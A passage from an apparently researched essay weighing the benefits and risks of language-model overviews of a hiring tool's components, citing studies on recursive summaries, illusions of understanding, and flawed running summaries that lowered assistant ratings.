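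The test used a single running summary rather than a pyramid, and a model from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more basic limitation is that the training rewards whatever helps answer questions somebody has already thought of. If none of those questions concerns a two-column CV, the training does not reward the model for learning that reading order matters.

### One reader for every component

The best argument for using a language model here is that a single model can read all the documents. Few people know both text recognition and résumé parsing well enough to see how a detail of one affects the other. In the hidden-profile experiments, language models did much better when given all the facts than when they had to pool facts split among separate agents. This is a reason to give a model the original descriptions wherever they fit, and to use recursion only for the rest. GPT-5's small bias against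 middle speakers suggests that some models can read long files fairly evenly.

A language model can also write a separate overview for the applicant, the auditor and each supplier, whereas a director's single summary of other people's reports has to serve everyone.

The main objection is that overviews of AI systems may leave readers believing they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett give the same warning about scientists who rely on AI tools. A clear account of four components reads just as smoothly when it leaves out the interaction between them. The medical experts found the recursive summaries clearer, although others rated them less accurate, and TreeReader's users felt they understood papers better but did not think they had performed better.

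A flawed summary can also be worse than none. Jeong and colleagues tested an assistant that saw only the latest turn of a conversation, with or without a running summary of what the user wanted. Summaries from the model trained only on the final score lowered the average satisfaction rating, given by another language model, by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale compared with no summary. Summaries from the model trained with both extra rewards raised it by only 0.05 points. The researchers attribute the drop to wrong assumptions about the user, which the assistant then acted on. Similarly, an employer who has read that the hiring tool's extractor is accurate may see no need to test it on a few unusual CVs, as an employer with no overview might.
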